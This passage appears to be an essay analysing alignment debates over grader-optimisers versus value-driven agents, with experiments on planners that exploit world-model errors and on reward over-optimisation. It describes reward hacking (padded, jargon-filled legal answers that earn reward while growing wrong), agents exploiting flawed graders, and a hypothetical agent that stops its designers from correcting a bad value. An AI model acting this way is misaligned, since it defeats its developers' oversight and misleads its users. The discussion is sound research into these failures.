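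The inequality also shows that Turner's argument requires plans that fool the grader and score higher than the best honest plan. The optimiser's curse establishes neither condition. $B$ is empty for a Go program that searches to the end of the game and counts wins, and for the bubble-gum grader. Turner's "always" therefore depends on a judgement about the graders that people can build for real-world tasks. That judgement is plausible for a simulated human, whom a plan can manipulate, but less obvious for a narrow formula, because an honest plan might also reach the highest possible score.

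No real planner examines every plan in a rich space, and Turner thinks agents can avoid the full strength of the curse by not trying to. But most real planners search near the plans that scored well in the last round, so they can reach overrated plans that random sampling would almost never find. Experiments are needed to find out how often this happens.

### Planners that exploit their world models

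A plan's score can be wrong through a false prediction or a false judgement. As before, $\hat{c}(p)$ is the predicted outcome of plan $p$, and $U$ scores outcomes. If $c(p)$ is the outcome that would really follow and $T$ is an outcome's true worth, the total error is

$$U(\hat{c}(p)) - T(c(p)) = \underbrace{U(\hat{c}(p)) - U(c(p))}_{\text{error in the world model}} + \underbrace{U(c(p)) - T(c(p))}_{\text{error in the score}}$$

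The delivery robot's mistake about the copy-room door is an error in the world model, and the rating network's overrating of barcode scans is an error in the score.

Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, measured errors in the world model almost in isolation. They took world models released by other researchers, which predict future image features, and used a planner to search for actions that would reach the situation shown in a goal image. In each round, the planner, which uses the cross-entropy method, tries 300 action sequences in the world model, keeps the 30 with the lowest predicted cost (the distance between the predicted outcome and the goal), and draws the next round's sequences from around those 30. After 30 rounds, it returns the average of the sequences it ends up with. Tian and colleagues also ran the current plan in a simulator after every round.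 They measured cost the same way for the predicted and simulated outcomes, so any gap between the two costs came from the world model.

In a navigation task called Wall, where an agent has to pass through a door between two rooms, the planner solved 56% of 148 problems after 11 rounds, 39% after 30 and only 28% after 60. The predicted cost fell throughout. After 30 rounds, the final plan failed on 52% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. Wherever the researchers could compare a failing final plan with an earlier successful one, the failing plan had the lower predicted cost. In one case the model predicted that the agent would reach the goal, but in the simulator the agent finished on the wrong side of the wall.

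Success fell less in other tasks, from 68% to 64% when a robot arm had to move a cube and from 80% to 77% in a second navigation task. Across thirteen combinations of world model, task and planner, seven lost between 14% and 68% of the problems they had solved at some point, and six lost 8% or less, including two that lost none. So a longer search often harms this kind of planner, but far from always, as we would expect from the statistics of light and heavy tails.

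Tian and colleagues tested whether various measurements could distinguish failing plans from successful ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The predicted cost scored 0.51 on Wall and 0.55 on the cube task. Checks for unusual predicted outcomes did little better, because the planner had chosen its actions to make the predicted outcome look like the goal. Restricting the planner to action sizes seen in training reduced the share of lost problems on Wall from 52% to 37%. It made no difference on the cube task, where the failing plans combined ordinary actions into a sequence that the model mispredicted.

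Some of the trouble on Wall came from position labels in the training data that disagreed with the images. The planner had found plans that exploited the mismatch. When the researchers fine-tuned a model on corrected labels, it reached 82%. This is still an example of the optimiser's curse, since a planner that searched less would have run into the bad labels less often, but it shows that better data can remove a large part of the problem.

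Gradient-based planners, which repeatedly adjust their actions in the direction that most improves the predicted outcome, have the same weakness. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) explains that nothing keeps such a planner near the behaviour in the world model's training data, so it drifts into situations that are rare or absent in that data.

### Rewards that people over-optimise

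Errors in the score are harder to measure, because usually nobody can compute the true worth of an outcome. In 2022 Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI found a way round this that most later work has copied. They used one large reward model, the gold model, in place of human judgement, and trained smaller proxy models on preference labels it generated. Then they optimised a language model against a proxy and tracked the gold reward. They measured the amount of optimisation by the KL divergence $K$ between the optimised model and the original. The gold reward at first rose roughly in proportion to $\sqrt{K}$, then levelled off or fell while the proxy reward kept rising. This happened both when they trained the language model by reinforcement learning and when they had it write many answers and kept the one with the highest proxy reward.

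Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much optimisation a given amount of preference data can support. In their theoretical model, answers have independent, normally distributed gold rewards with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the proxy learns from $M$ comparisons between pairs of answers. The expected improvement $\Delta$ over the original model then satisfies

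$$\Delta \le \sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K, \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

where $p$ is the fraction of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, additional search cannot raise this limit, and only more data can. Data is a slow remedy. Ignoring constants, doubling the limit takes four times the logarithm, which means going from 1,000 comparisons to a trillion.

A test of the formula used a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. The language model generated 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, which gave up to 300,000 comparisons. A curve of the predicted shape explained 97–99% of the variation in the results. The theory assumes light-tailed rewards, which is the favourable case, and even then search runs out of useful information fairly soon.

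A learned score can also fail much more abruptly. *Better Call Reward* (2026) tracked the imperfect reward used to train a language model on legal questions, along with the accuracy of the model's answers. It reports that accuracy on 320 test questions fell by 43 percentage points over training, with the model going from right to wrong on 141 questions and from wrong to right on 4. The answers grew longer by 86 words on average and used more citations and legal jargon, and an index of how lawyerly they looked rose from 0.84 to 0.98. Accuracy began to fall early in training. Between steps 15 and 45, the reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09 while accuracy on a smaller test set fell from 50% to 33%, although the model had barely moved from its starting point as measured by KL divergence.

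Heavy-tailed errors could explain such results, and Kwa and colleagues looked for them in two publicly available reward models. They scored 30,000 random strings of text with each model, and used the larger one to score another 16,000 texts from a language model. The rewards mostly followed a normal distribution, with one ambiguous case. They also ran an automated search for strings with unusually high rewards. The highest scored about 2.2, compared with an average of 0.3 for ordinary answers. This is light-tailed behaviour, but there are more than $10^{2000}$ possible strings, so they could not rule out extreme errors elsewhere. Optimising against these models should have been safe if only the tails mattered. Kwa and colleagues think reward models fail anyway because their errors depend on true quality, so the features that earn an undeserved reward also make an answer worse. The legal model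 fits this account, since padding and jargon earned reward while the answers became less accurate.

Researchers disagree about how general the rise and fall is. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports a finding by Khalaf and colleagues that early improvement followed by decline is inevitable for a broad class of methods that select among answers. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes the same research as finding several possible patterns, including steady improvement, immediate decline, and decline followed by improvement. As a counterexample to any universal rule, it offers a proxy that scores every answer exactly 5 points too high. This proxy still ranks the answers perfectly, so no amount of selection does any harm. The two descriptions are compatible if the decline is inevitable only under conditions that some proxies do not meet.

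### Rewarding the means as well as the end

In all these cases the true result worsens as optimisation increases. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025 preprint, accepted by a conference for 2026) describes an error that ruins the result even when the agent has very few options to choose from. The paper concerns the difference between a situation's reward and its value, which also counts the rewards likely to follow. Being at the recipient's door with a parcel earns no reward in itself, but it has high value because a delivery usually follows.

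A proxy reward $\hat{r}$ conflates the two to degree $\beta$ if, apart from a change of scale or a constant, it equals

$$\hat{r} = (1-\beta)\, r + \beta V_*$$

where $r$ is the true reward and $V_*$ is the value of each state under the best policy. One might expect a small $\beta$ to be harmless or even helpful, since it rewards the agent for making progress.

The paper's counterexample has three states, which the delivery robot can illustrate. The robot waits in the mailroom for a parcel, at a reward of 0 per step, and a parcel arrives with a small probability $\epsilon$ at each step. It then takes the parcel to the recipient's door, which has a reward of −1. From there it can hand the parcel over, for a large reward $M$, and return to the mailroom, or it can stay at the door. If it always delivers, its average reward per step is

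$$\frac{\epsilon (M - 1)}{1 + 2\epsilon}$$

With $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $M = 100$, this comes to 0.97. Staying at the door earns −1 per step forever, the worst possible average.

If the mailroom has a value of 0, being at the door has a value of about 97 and handing the parcel over about 99. A proxy that conflates reward and value by 5% therefore gives a reward of 0.95 × (−1) + 0.05 × 97, or about 3.9, for standing at the door, and almost exactly 100 for the handover. A robot that delivers parcels averages a proxy reward of only 1.02 per step because it spends nearly all its time in the mailroom, while one that stays at the door gets 3.9 on every step. The robot that maximises the proxy therefore goes to the door once and never hands anything over. In this example, any conflation above about 2% has the same effect.

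Marklund and colleagues prove that for any fixed degree of conflation, however small, the best policy by the proxy is the worst policy in reality if $M$ is large enough and $\epsilon$ small enough. They attribute the danger to environments where the agent cannot often visit the states with high reward but can stay as long as it likes in states with high value and poor reward.

Learning rewards from people naturally leads to conflation. In the lecture notes *Reward Learning*, Van Roy (2025) considers a robot whose goal is to reach treasure in the corner of a grid. If a person compares two short clips and the robot reaches the treasure in neither, they will prefer the clip where it moves towards the treasure. The standard method assumes that people judge clips only by the rewards within them, so it treats moving towards the treasure as rewarding in itself. Marklund and colleagues show that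 if people choose by value and compare single moves from the same state, this method learns the value function instead of the reward, which is complete conflation. With $\epsilon = 0.01$, the robot then gets stuck for any $M$ above about 1.01.

Something similar happened in an earlier study by Borja Ibarz and colleagues, where an agent learned to play the video game Montezuma's Revenge from a reward that the researchers had fitted to human judgements. The player has to use a ladder on the way to a key, and people had approved of progress up the ladder. The trained agent stayed on the top rung indefinitely. Marklund and colleagues' theorem covers only the three-state example, and they expect their exact definition of conflation to be too strict for real learned rewards.

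Their result shows a failure that the optimiser's curse does not cover. The robot chooses between two actions in two states, so it has only four fixed policies, and its world model is perfect. It fails because the score systematically overrates a state that people like for good reason. Narrowing the search would not help much, since the bad policy is among the first that any search would try.

### Diamonds and human values

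Turner also claims that graders are no easier to build for simple goals than for complicated ones. He predicts that a superintelligent agent searching a large space of real-world plans would exploit the grader whether the goal was producing diamonds, petting dogs, planting flowers, moving a single strawberry or playing tic-tac-toe. He infers that the difficulty comes from this method of choosing plans and has little to do with the goal.

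The error has two parts, and he is right about the part that comes from the world model. Errors in the world model affect every goal, and the Wall experiments are good evidence that a simple goal doesn't protect against them. The goal was only to get to the other side of a wall, yet a planner began to fail on half the problems it had solved before.

Errors in the score depend on the goal. A designer who wants diamonds can reward only finished diamonds and give no credit for a promising mine, which avoids the conflation of means with ends that Marklund and colleagues describe. Nobody can write down human values that way, so designers have to learn them from people's choices, which mix the two. Tic-tac-toe is an even clearer exception if the agent can act only on the board. The nine squares can be filled in at most 362,880 orders, and a program can search them all using the exact rules without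 finding an error to exploit. Turner's prediction for tic-tac-toe depends on letting the agent act outside the game, for example by influencing whoever reports the result.

Experience also reveals errors in the model more readily than errors in the score. An agent that expects to be through the door but ends up facing a wall learns that its model was wrong and can plan again. On the cube task, Tian and colleagues report 64% success with a single plan and 70% with replanning. The robot standing at the recipient's door gets no signal that its score is wrong, because it receives exactly the reward it predicted.

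## Whether acting from values avoids the problem

The robot at the recipient's door fails because its score is wrong and it acts on it. Turner thinks designers can avoid this kind of failure without a better score. In a follow-up to his essays on graders, he asks how to build a clever agent that makes lots of diamonds if nobody can grade every plan it might think of. He proposes rewarding a pretrained model for collecting diamonds until it values them, then letting that value guide its planning.

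The argument has three premises: that values can be inexact and still lead to good results, that an agent's values guide its search for plans and are not the target of that search, and that an agent that can think about its own thinking will avoid plans that would fool it. Several objectors agreed with Turner that searching hard for highly graded plans is dangerous, but doubted that acting from values is any safer.

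### Values that are roughly right

Turner thinks values in general can survive small changes. Someone who loses one of the thousands of rules behind a liking for candy still likes candy. Turner also compares two pupils who both value school. One cares a little more about grades and picks up tricks for passing tests. The other cares a little more about learning and forgets some quizzes while reading extra physics books. Neither has missed some exactly correct way of valuing school, and both will probably get good grades and learn a lot.

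A value can even fail badly in some situations without doing much damage overall. Turner imagines a man who is kind everywhere except in one holiday home, where he becomes abusive towards his wife. If the man knows this about himself and isn't already there, he will stay away and try to change. Turner also imagines having a shard that takes over all his decisions whenever he sees a certain QR code and otherwise does nothing. He thinks his life would probably turn out much the same. A comparable fault in an argmax planner's score would matter far more, because the planner would seek out the code if plans that included it scored highly enough.

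Charles Foster, who commented on drafts of the essay, pointed out that this dependence on context also has a drawback. A value that designers instil in one context may stay inactive in another where they need it. For example, a delivery robot that learned to be careful around people in corridors might not be careful in the lift.

Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, argued that graders can tolerate missing parts too. He imagined a grader made of a billion patterns, each with its own grade. It compares a plan with all of them and takes a weighted average:

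$$G(p) = \frac{\sum_i w_i(p)\, g_i}{\sum_i w_i(p)}$$

Here $g_i$ is the grade attached to pattern $i$, and $w_i(p)$ measures how closely plan $p$ resembles that pattern. Byrnes thought the grader would probably work as before without a few of the patterns.

He is right about ordinary plans. Suppose a plan resembles 1,000 patterns equally, and all of them should have a grade of 8, but one has a grade of 1,000 by mistake. The plan's grade averages out to about 9. A strange plan that resembles only the faulty pattern gets 1,000. The fault will hardly affect an agent that compares familiar plans, but an agent that searches widely will find it. Tolerance for error therefore depends more on how far an agent searches from ordinary plans than on whether it has a grader. Turner's candy lover is also protected by not searching far.

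Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at DeepMind, thought the danger was that designers would instil the wrong concept, rather than leave out a rule. Suppose an agent produces pictures of diamonds, and its designers mistake them for real diamonds and reward it. The reward strengthens the agent's tendency to favour plans that produce pictures. Or suppose the agent earns its rewards while thinking of diamonds as pretty, transparent rocks. Much later, it might fill the universe with clear quartz. The mother in Turner's parable could make a similar mistake and raise an "almost-value-child", who values challenging work, enrols in harder and harder courses and gets worse and worse grades. The maze network went wrong in a similar way when it learned to pursue the corner as well as the cheese.

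Another commenter worried about concepts that are too vague. An AI that values people would have to decide whether copying someone's mind into a computer kills them, and whether it is enough to keep everyone alive in a coma. The AI's value leaves these questions open, though they matter enormously to the people concerned, so the problem arises even when no plan has fooled the AI. The same commenter doubted that behaviour changes smoothly as shards get stronger. A somewhat stronger candy shard might suddenly make killing everyone and taking their candy seem worthwhile to the agent. Turner agreed that such abrupt changes would occur and called them a key source of danger. He wanted to find out which alterations to an agent's values cause them and which are harmless. Until someone does, designers can't rely on the tolerance that his examples describe.

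### Wrong values pursued hard

Turner thinks that values need not withstand a hard search because the agent does not search against them. In his account, shards do the optimising, using the world model and the planner as tools. The candy shard uses the planner to find ways to get candy, and nothing directs the planner to look for a stimulus that would overexcite that shard.

Shah drew the opposite conclusion from the same account. If shards do the optimising, then a shard for pictures of diamonds will use all of the agent's intelligence to get pictures. He argued that any capable agent's plans have been very strongly selected to meet some standard. In nearly every proposal he considered promising, human judgement influences that standard, whether people judge plans directly or reward an agent in training. If this introduces an error, the agent's plans will be excellent by a slightly wrong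 standard, and the results may be terrible.

Byrnes made a similar point by distinguishing several understandings of "diamond". Let $D_h(p)$ be the number of diamonds that plan $p$ produces by the programmer's understanding, $D_g(p)$ the number by the grader's, and $D_a(p)$ the number by the agent's own. A grader-optimiser looks for plans with a high $D_g$, and a value-executing agent chooses plans with a high $D_a$. For the programmer, these break down in the same way:

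$$D_g = D_h + (D_g - D_h), \qquad D_a = D_h + (D_a - D_h)$$

In both designs, a plan can do well because it makes what the programmer calls diamonds or because the agent's understanding of diamonds differs from the programmer's. Byrnes thought that the value-executing agent seems free of conflict only because the programmer has been left out of the description. When their understandings differ, the agent believes it has found a clever way to make diamonds, while the programmer believes the agent has found a loophole.

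Byrnes suspected that Turner's real objection was to simple graders that never change and have to judge a huge range of plans. After they talked, Turner attributed the apparent disagreement to his own unclear writing and clarified what he meant by a grader-optimiser. That settles the definition, but the programmer faces the same problem whether or not the agent is called a grader-optimiser.

Turner answered a similar objection by arguing that preferences can differ without working against each other. If he likes latte and his child likes mocha, the child isn't searching for drinks that maximise the difference between their tastes. He accepted that an AI that valued paperclips would systematically choose plans that people consider bad. He thought this would happen because taking power away from people helps with many goals, not because of the optimiser's curse.

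The coffee example shows that an agent need not care about the gap between its values and someone else's, but the same is true of a grader-optimiser, as Shah showed in a later exchange. A defender of Turner had written that a value-executing agent does not particularly want to do things that its own values favour and people's values oppose, and has no reason to widen the gap. Shah replaced "values" with "evaluations" in the passage and asked which part had become false. A high grade for real diamonds would serve a grader-optimiser's goal just as well. It ends up exploiting the grader's errors because they are one way to get a high grade, and a wrong value can lead to bad results in the same way.

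Turner gave a reason to expect the two agents to consider different plans. An animal-welfare activist and a businessman think of different plans because each has spent years learning about what they care about. Similarly, an agent trained to raise a grader's output learns about the grader, while one trained to make diamonds learns about diamonds. Shah accepted this but replied that the difference then lies in the history of rewards, which Turner's comparison had mostly left out. If that history included rewards for pictures of diamonds, the agent trained to make diamonds would be good at thinking of ways to make pictures.

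### One difficulty or two

The defender in that exchange, apparently Foster, argued that Shah was conflating how an agent should think with how designers can get it to think that way. His example was the video game CoinRun, in which the player tries to reach a coin. An agent that always gets the coin may care about the coin or about the right-hand end of the level, where the coin usually is. Its past behaviour cannot show which, so to find out, designers have to move the coin or examine how the agent decides.

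Every design faces this difficulty. According to Foster, a grader-optimiser adds another, because its designers also need a grader that it can't exploit. With a value-executing agent, instilling the right motive is enough. The agent then has its own reasons to improve its judgement and avoid being tricked, so the designers don't have to supply a perfect procedure for evaluating plans.

The argument can be put in terms of probability. Let $X_g$ mean that designers successfully instil the wish for high grades, $X_v$ that they successfully instil the value itself, and $Y$ that the grader withstands the agent. Then

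$$P(\text{grader design works}) = P(X_g)\,P(Y \mid X_g), \qquad P(\text{value design works}) = P(X_v)$$

If all the probabilities on the right are 0.5, the grader design works 25% of the time and the value design 50%. This comparison assumes the two motives are about equally hard to instil. Foster defended the assumption by arguing that an agent has to learn a concept in either case, and that "diamond" should not be much harder to learn than "the grader".

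Shah replied that the size of the errors matters, not their number. He thought that an AI acting on his present values would do about as well as one acting on the values he would hold after long reflection, so he was willing to ignore that difference. He considered the important gap to be between the plans he would rate highly and the plans that are good by his values. Whether that gap is worse than the errors in instilling values directly depends on how large each is. If wanting high grades were easier to instil, with a probability of 0.9, and the grader held up 60% of the time, the grader design would work 54% of the time, slightly more often than instilling values directly.

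He also doubted that the difficulties were separate. Designers who can't accurately judge an AI's plans will reward some of the wrong ones, and so instil the wrong values. Instilling the right values therefore requires accurate judgement, but anyone who can judge plans accurately already has a robust grader. On this view, a team that could make the value design work would already have $Y$. Shah called the argument loose. Its weak point, he said, is that judgement 80% of the way to perfect might be enough to instil a value, while a grader under attack might need more than 99%.

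Shah then set the challenge of finding either a way to instil values that would not also provide a robust grader, or a failure caused by an exploited grader that had no similarly likely counterpart among value-executing agents. He ruled out stories about what an agent "tries" to do or "cares" about unless they ended in bad outcomes. For example, a grader-optimiser might alter its own brain to feel that it has lots of diamonds. Shah's counterpart is an agent that was rewarded when it could see diamonds, came to value the sight of them, and altered its brain to see them everywhere.

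Acting from values might avoid the problem because an agent's own shards can draw on what the planner knew when it wrote the plan. A grader that receives only the finished plan, such as making a certain DNA sequence and releasing it in a pond, may have no idea what the sequence does. Shah accepted this for graders that see only the plan, but said that a good grader would see the reasoning too. Designers also need to see that reasoning when they train a value-executing agent, or they will reward the wrong plans.

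A better answer is that designers of a value-executing agent only have to judge its plans accurately while the value is forming, when the agent may still be less capable than they are, whereas a grader has to judge every plan the agent ever produces. In the parable, value-child's mother has to recognise hard work in a schoolboy, but evaluation-child's mother has to provide a standard that an adult much cleverer than she is can't exploit.

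Shah replied that a value-executing agent also isn't obviously safe as it becomes more intelligent. He expected that several people would ruin themselves if they could edit their own brains. An agent that avoided this would do so by reflecting on its values and thinking ahead about changes to itself. A good grader could require the same caution, and could reject plans that made the agent much more intelligent without improving the grader to match. But Foster pointed out, and Shah agreed, that the grader would have to grade at least one such careful plan higher than every plan that tricks it. A value-executing agent doesn't need that guarantee, though its value has to form correctly and then persist.

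The timing advantage is therefore real, but it depends on designers judging accurately early in training. Recent models already exploit faults in tests that their developers or outside evaluators wrote, so designers may be able to recognise good work easily for only a short time. If the agent learns to produce convincing pictures of diamonds before it firmly values diamonds, the designers lose the advantage.

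By the end of the exchange, Foster agreed that value-executing agents weren't obviously more promising, though he still favoured them on balance. If designers could read an agent's reasons for choosing a plan, he argued, they could check whether a grader-optimiser expected a high grade for a bad reason. But their safety would then depend on a check that the agent had no wish to preserve, so he would rather use the same tools to shape what the agent wants.

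Shah's remaining reason for liking graders was that people often don't know what they want an AI to want. A grader can represent uncertainty about whether diamonds or sapphires are better, and give its top grade to a plan that helps resolve it. He would choose the grader-optimiser for tasks like that if he had to pick one of the two designs. Foster replied that designers don't need a precise definition to instil a value directly. Researchers had trained an agent to do a backflip by asking people to judge its attempts, and he thought the agent had learned to do backflips, not to pursue high ratings. He agreed that some flexibility is useful, and expected designers to want values such as helping people who are hurt, where the right action depends on what the person needs.

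### Avoiding thoughts that mislead

Turner treats the choice of what to think about next as a decision, so an agent's shards influence it as they influence any other. Before the agent works through a plan in detail, it can predict what will come of doing so. Suppose plan $p$ involves an AI so persuasive that anyone who imagines it in enough detail will want to build it. Turner's sketch gives the two evaluations as

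$$E(\text{think through } p) = -1, \qquad E(p) = 2{,}147{,}483{,}647$$

The second number stands for the largest value an ordinary integer variable can typically hold. The agent would give the plan that rating if it thought the plan through. But it first has to decide whether to do so, predicts that thinking it through would lead to fewer diamonds, and does something else.

The agent can also reject a method of search, as Turner's diamond planner could reject a very wide search. Foster noted that an argmax planner predicts the result of carrying out each plan, but never the result of choosing plans by argmax.

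Turner doesn't claim that this removes all error. For example, someone choosing among three research directions may reject the best one because they were grumpy when they considered it. Turner expects such errors to be tolerable because the person is choosing from a few ordinary options, none of which was selected for its ability to mislead them.

An agent needs some standard by which its own evaluation could be wrong. Vivek Hebbar, who had discussed the essay with Turner, suggested that the agent is loyal to an ideal utility function that its evaluator only approximates. The evaluator could then recognise that the plan it rates most highly is probably bad according to that function. Turner thought the agent needs no hidden ideal, since a diamond shard can weigh against any method of thinking that it predicts will produce few diamonds. Another commenter distinguished how good a plan looks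 beforehand from how good it turns out to be. For example, a friend may talk someone into trying coffee, which they then find disgusting. This distinction accounts for false predictions but doesn't help with a wrong concept, because an agent that wants pictures of diamonds will be satisfied with them both before and after it gets them.

The premise also requires the agent to recognise a misleading plan from a brief description, before examining it properly. This is harder when the plan looks ordinary than when the description mentions a manipulative superintelligence. In the experiments by Tian and colleagues, predicted cost and checks for unusual predictions did little to distinguish failing plans from successful ones. Those planners could not reflect on their own methods, but a reflective agent with the same world model would have started from the same information.

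The commenter tailcalled raised a case of this kind. Suppose value-child reads some popular neuroscience, decides that brain surgery would make him work harder, and starts planning to have it. His world model predicts that he would never get distracted afterwards, so his hard-work shard favours the plan. Because he wants to work hard, he has a reason to ask a neurologist whether the surgery would help, and he would abandon the plan if the answer was no. But he will only ask if he suspects that he understands the brain poorly, so reflection helps him to the extent that he knows where his knowledge is weak.

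Shards can also mislead one another. Turner imagines a shard for luxury goods that proposes buying a golden laptop and, to win over the altruism shard, emphasises that the purchase would stimulate the economy and help people. In people, he says, this is usually called motivated reasoning. It is an exception to his claim that values are not optimised against, because one part of the agent is looking for whatever another part will approve. Turner expects the problem to disappear once an agent is intelligent enough for its shards to strike a bargain, but the agent would have to reach that stage without doing serious harm.

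### Diamonds with impurities

In Shah's most difficult case, an AI that already values diamonds runs a vast number of diamond factories and finds a process that uses less energy but leaves some impurities. Even a 0.001% saving is large at that scale, so the AI thinks hard about whether the product would still count as diamond. Shah suggested that in planning for efficiency, the AI is implicitly searching for errors in its concept of a diamond, and that it has to spend effort defending the concept. The case involves no false predictions or conflict between shards.

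Foster replied that the AI's desire for diamonds would guide this thinking too. If it judged each change only against its current limit and allowed 10% more impurity each time, 25 changes would raise the limit more than tenfold. But the AI could foresee this and commit to a fixed threshold before accepting the first change. Foster guessed, with low confidence, that it would settle on roughly the level of impurity it considered normal when it first learned what diamonds are.

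Shah agreed that this agent would try not to corrupt its values, but argued that a reflective grader-optimiser would be equally careful. For example, Bill, who wants only to believe that he has diamonds, might consider putting electrodes in his brain. He might then worry that the person who felt the satisfaction would no longer be him, and study consciousness before going ahead. Foster had first claimed that grader-optimisers would see, on reflection, that they were working against their own interests. He withdrew this claim for agents that have no notion of their grader being wrong, since they can pursue high grades consistently.

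Reflection therefore protects whatever values an agent has, even bad ones. Turner partly agrees, since he expects intelligent agents to avoid fooling themselves whatever their values are. So reflection cannot turn a bad value into a good one. An agent that values pictures of diamonds and thinks carefully about its future would have a reason to stop its designers from correcting that value.

### Dangerous ideas that people think of unaided

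Wei Dai, a computer scientist, pointed out that we already have plenty of experience with shard-based agents, because shard theory says people are such agents. People can reflect on their thinking, yet they still join cults and adopt disastrous ideologies. Turner replied that in most of these cases other people had shaped the ideas to win converts. Dai thought many such ideas came instead from people who were sincerely trying to answer hard questions. Turner accepted that dangerous thoughts were more common than he had supposed, but did not think this affected his argument against argmax search.

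Dai was more concerned about the amount of thinking involved. Suppose a fraction $q$ of ideas are dangerous, an agent seriously considers $N$ ideas, and reflection stops a fraction $f$ of the dangerous ones. The expected number that get through is

$$N q\,(1 - f)$$

Suppose, for illustration, that one idea in a million is dangerous and a person seriously considers 1,000 ideas in a lifetime. Without reflection, about one person in 1,000 would come across a dangerous idea. A society of 10 million people would consider 10 billion ideas, of which 10,000 would be dangerous. Dai argued that an AI as capable as a whole society might have to search as much as the society does. To let through only one dangerous idea on average, the AI's reflection would have to stop 99.99% of the dangerous ideas it considered.

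The AI might also consider ideas far from ordinary human experience, of which a larger share could be dangerous. A society also has some protection that a single agent lacks, because most people who adopt a terrible idea have neighbours who think it is terrible. Turner could answer that a good reflective agent's $f$ would be very high. Nobody has measured $f$ or $q$, so the premise that reflection is enough rests on a guess about both. Dai would prefer to work out what correct reasoning is, so that people and AI systems could tell which thoughts are safe.

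Turner imagined a related objection from Soares, the critic of his diamond proposal. The objection is that as an agent becomes more intelligent, it implicitly considers more options, so the optimiser's curse returns. Turner replied that an agent that cares about diamonds doesn't want the kind of intelligence that would make it delude itself, and will avoid improvements that it expects to do this. He accepted that the agent then has its own alignment problem whenever it changes itself or builds a successor, but thought it would have advantages over people in solving it.

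### Shards that become explicit goals

All of this assumes that a mature agent still decides through shards. One critic thought that only young agents do. Suppose a pandemic closes value-child's school, and he goes to live on a tropical island with a grandmother who bakes cakes and never disciplines him. His hard-work shard formed in classrooms, and little on the island activates it. But he can work out that he values working hard, make it an explicit goal, and look ahead for anything that might distract him.

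In the critic's other example, someone who dislikes spiders accepts a bet to sleep in a haunted house. They never imagine the night in enough detail to think of spiders, so the shard behind that dislike doesn't activate until they wake up with one on their nose. Someone who has put the dislike into words can check every plan for spiders.

In the critic's view, this answers Turner's complaint that maximising a value is a type error. A shard may not contain a quantity to maximise. But an agent can study when the shard becomes active, conclude that its purpose is to make the agent work hard, and choose plans by

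$$V(p) = h\big(\hat{c}(p)\big)$$

where $\hat{c}(p)$ is the predicted outcome of the plan and $h$ measures how hard the agent works in it. A mature agent would do this for all its values and combine them into one utility function. A kind person who came to serve only the general happiness might do terrible things for its sake. An AI with a shard for keeping people around might conclude that the shard serves some more abstract purpose that doesn't require any people.

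A defender of shard theory replied that knowing about a value doesn't supply the motivation to act on it. If someone notices that a plan involves spiders, their objection has to come from the same shard that reacts to real spiders. He saw planning as shards acting repeatedly on their own outputs, with no separate planner that could take over from them. He also doubted that mature agents would want a single utility function. Someone who values time with their family wouldn't spend years working out a formula for its worth before going home. An AI that needed successors could make exact copies of itself, which would avoid the risk of writing down the wrong function.

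The critic answered that most people don't take their abstract conclusions very seriously, but some do, and a superintelligent AI would. The critic added that such an AI would be able to convert its values into a utility function accurately enough to trust the result.

The haunted house example supports the critic more than the defender allows. Explicit goals are most useful in unfamiliar situations, where an agent's shards are least likely to become active, so capable agents have a good reason to form them even if shards supply all the motivation. But an agent with an explicit goal need not be a grader-optimiser. The boy on the island wants to work hard, not to get a high value of $V$, and he will still drop a plan if he learns that the prediction behind it was false. He does lose some of the tolerance for inexact values. Once he uses $h$ to compare plans in every situation, a mistake in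 $h$ can affect situations where his original shard would have been inactive or outweighed by other shards.

### What survives of the three premises

Turner is right that an agent's values need not be exact if the errors are missing or weakened rules and the agent stays near familiar situations. This doesn't hold if the agent has learned the wrong concepts, and the room for error shrinks as the agent relies more on explicit goals. Designers therefore have to get the agent to value the right thing, though they don't have to make that value robust to every possible plan.

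The claim that values direct the search is right about an agent's motivation, except in cases like the golden laptop. An agent that wants diamonds has no reason to look for weaknesses in its own judgement that would lead it to accept something else. But this helps people much less if "diamond" means something different to the agent than it does to them.

An agent that can reflect has good reason to avoid traps it can recognise, including argmax search itself. This answers Turner's original worry about agents that search for errors in their own evaluations. Reflection offers less protection against traps that look like ordinary plans, and it would help an agent with the wrong values keep those values.

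Together, the premises mean that designers don't have to grade every plan, but do have to instill the right value while they can still judge the agent's behaviour. Shah suggests that 80% accuracy might be enough for instilling the value, while grading plans might require 99%. Researchers could test this by introducing the same rate of mistakes into the rewards that train one agent and into the grader that another agent tries to satisfy, then comparing how each behaves as it searches more widely. Neither side in the debate cites such an experiment.

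## Whether planning over a learned model can be dispensed with

Value-child still plans. He predicts what will happen if he keeps talking to his friends, and he walks off because of that prediction. Turner told Christiano that he didn't think designers could avoid planning or needed to avoid it. Millidge went further and argued that on some tasks an agent can make progress only by optimising against a learned score.

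### The argument for necessity

Millidge's comment to Turner is short, but it can be laid out in six steps:

1. An agent can find out what to do by copying someone, by practising, or by working out the results of its actions with a world model.
2. On some tasks there is nobody to copy.
3. On some of these, the agent cannot practise enough, because attempts are slow, expensive or dangerous.
4. On those tasks the agent has to rely on its world model.
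5. A world model predicts what will happen, but does not supply the true reward for it. The agent has to judge its predictions with a learned reward function.
6. The agent can therefore make progress only by optimising against a learned reward.

An AI that had to run the first factory on the Moon would meet the conditions in steps 2 and 3. Most of the dispute concerns steps 4 to 6.

Beren Millidge (2022), in *AGI will have learnt reward models*, defends step 5 with the example of a handwritten reward function for an AI that makes paperclips. If the function takes the AI's observations as input, the designer has to know beforehand what a universe full of paperclips looks like. The AI also gets credit only for paperclips it can see, so it would score higher by staring at its existing paperclips than by looking away to make more. If the function instead takes the AI's internal estimate of the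 state of the world as input, the designer has to know how a future superintelligence will represent paperclips. The function would also break whenever the AI learned something that reorganised those representations. Millidge admits that this doesn't prove a handwritten function impossible.

Chess and Go are exceptions because their rules define winning exactly, but programs still need some way to judge unfinished positions. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, used a hand-written formula that weighed the pieces and other features of the position, while AlphaGo used a learned network.

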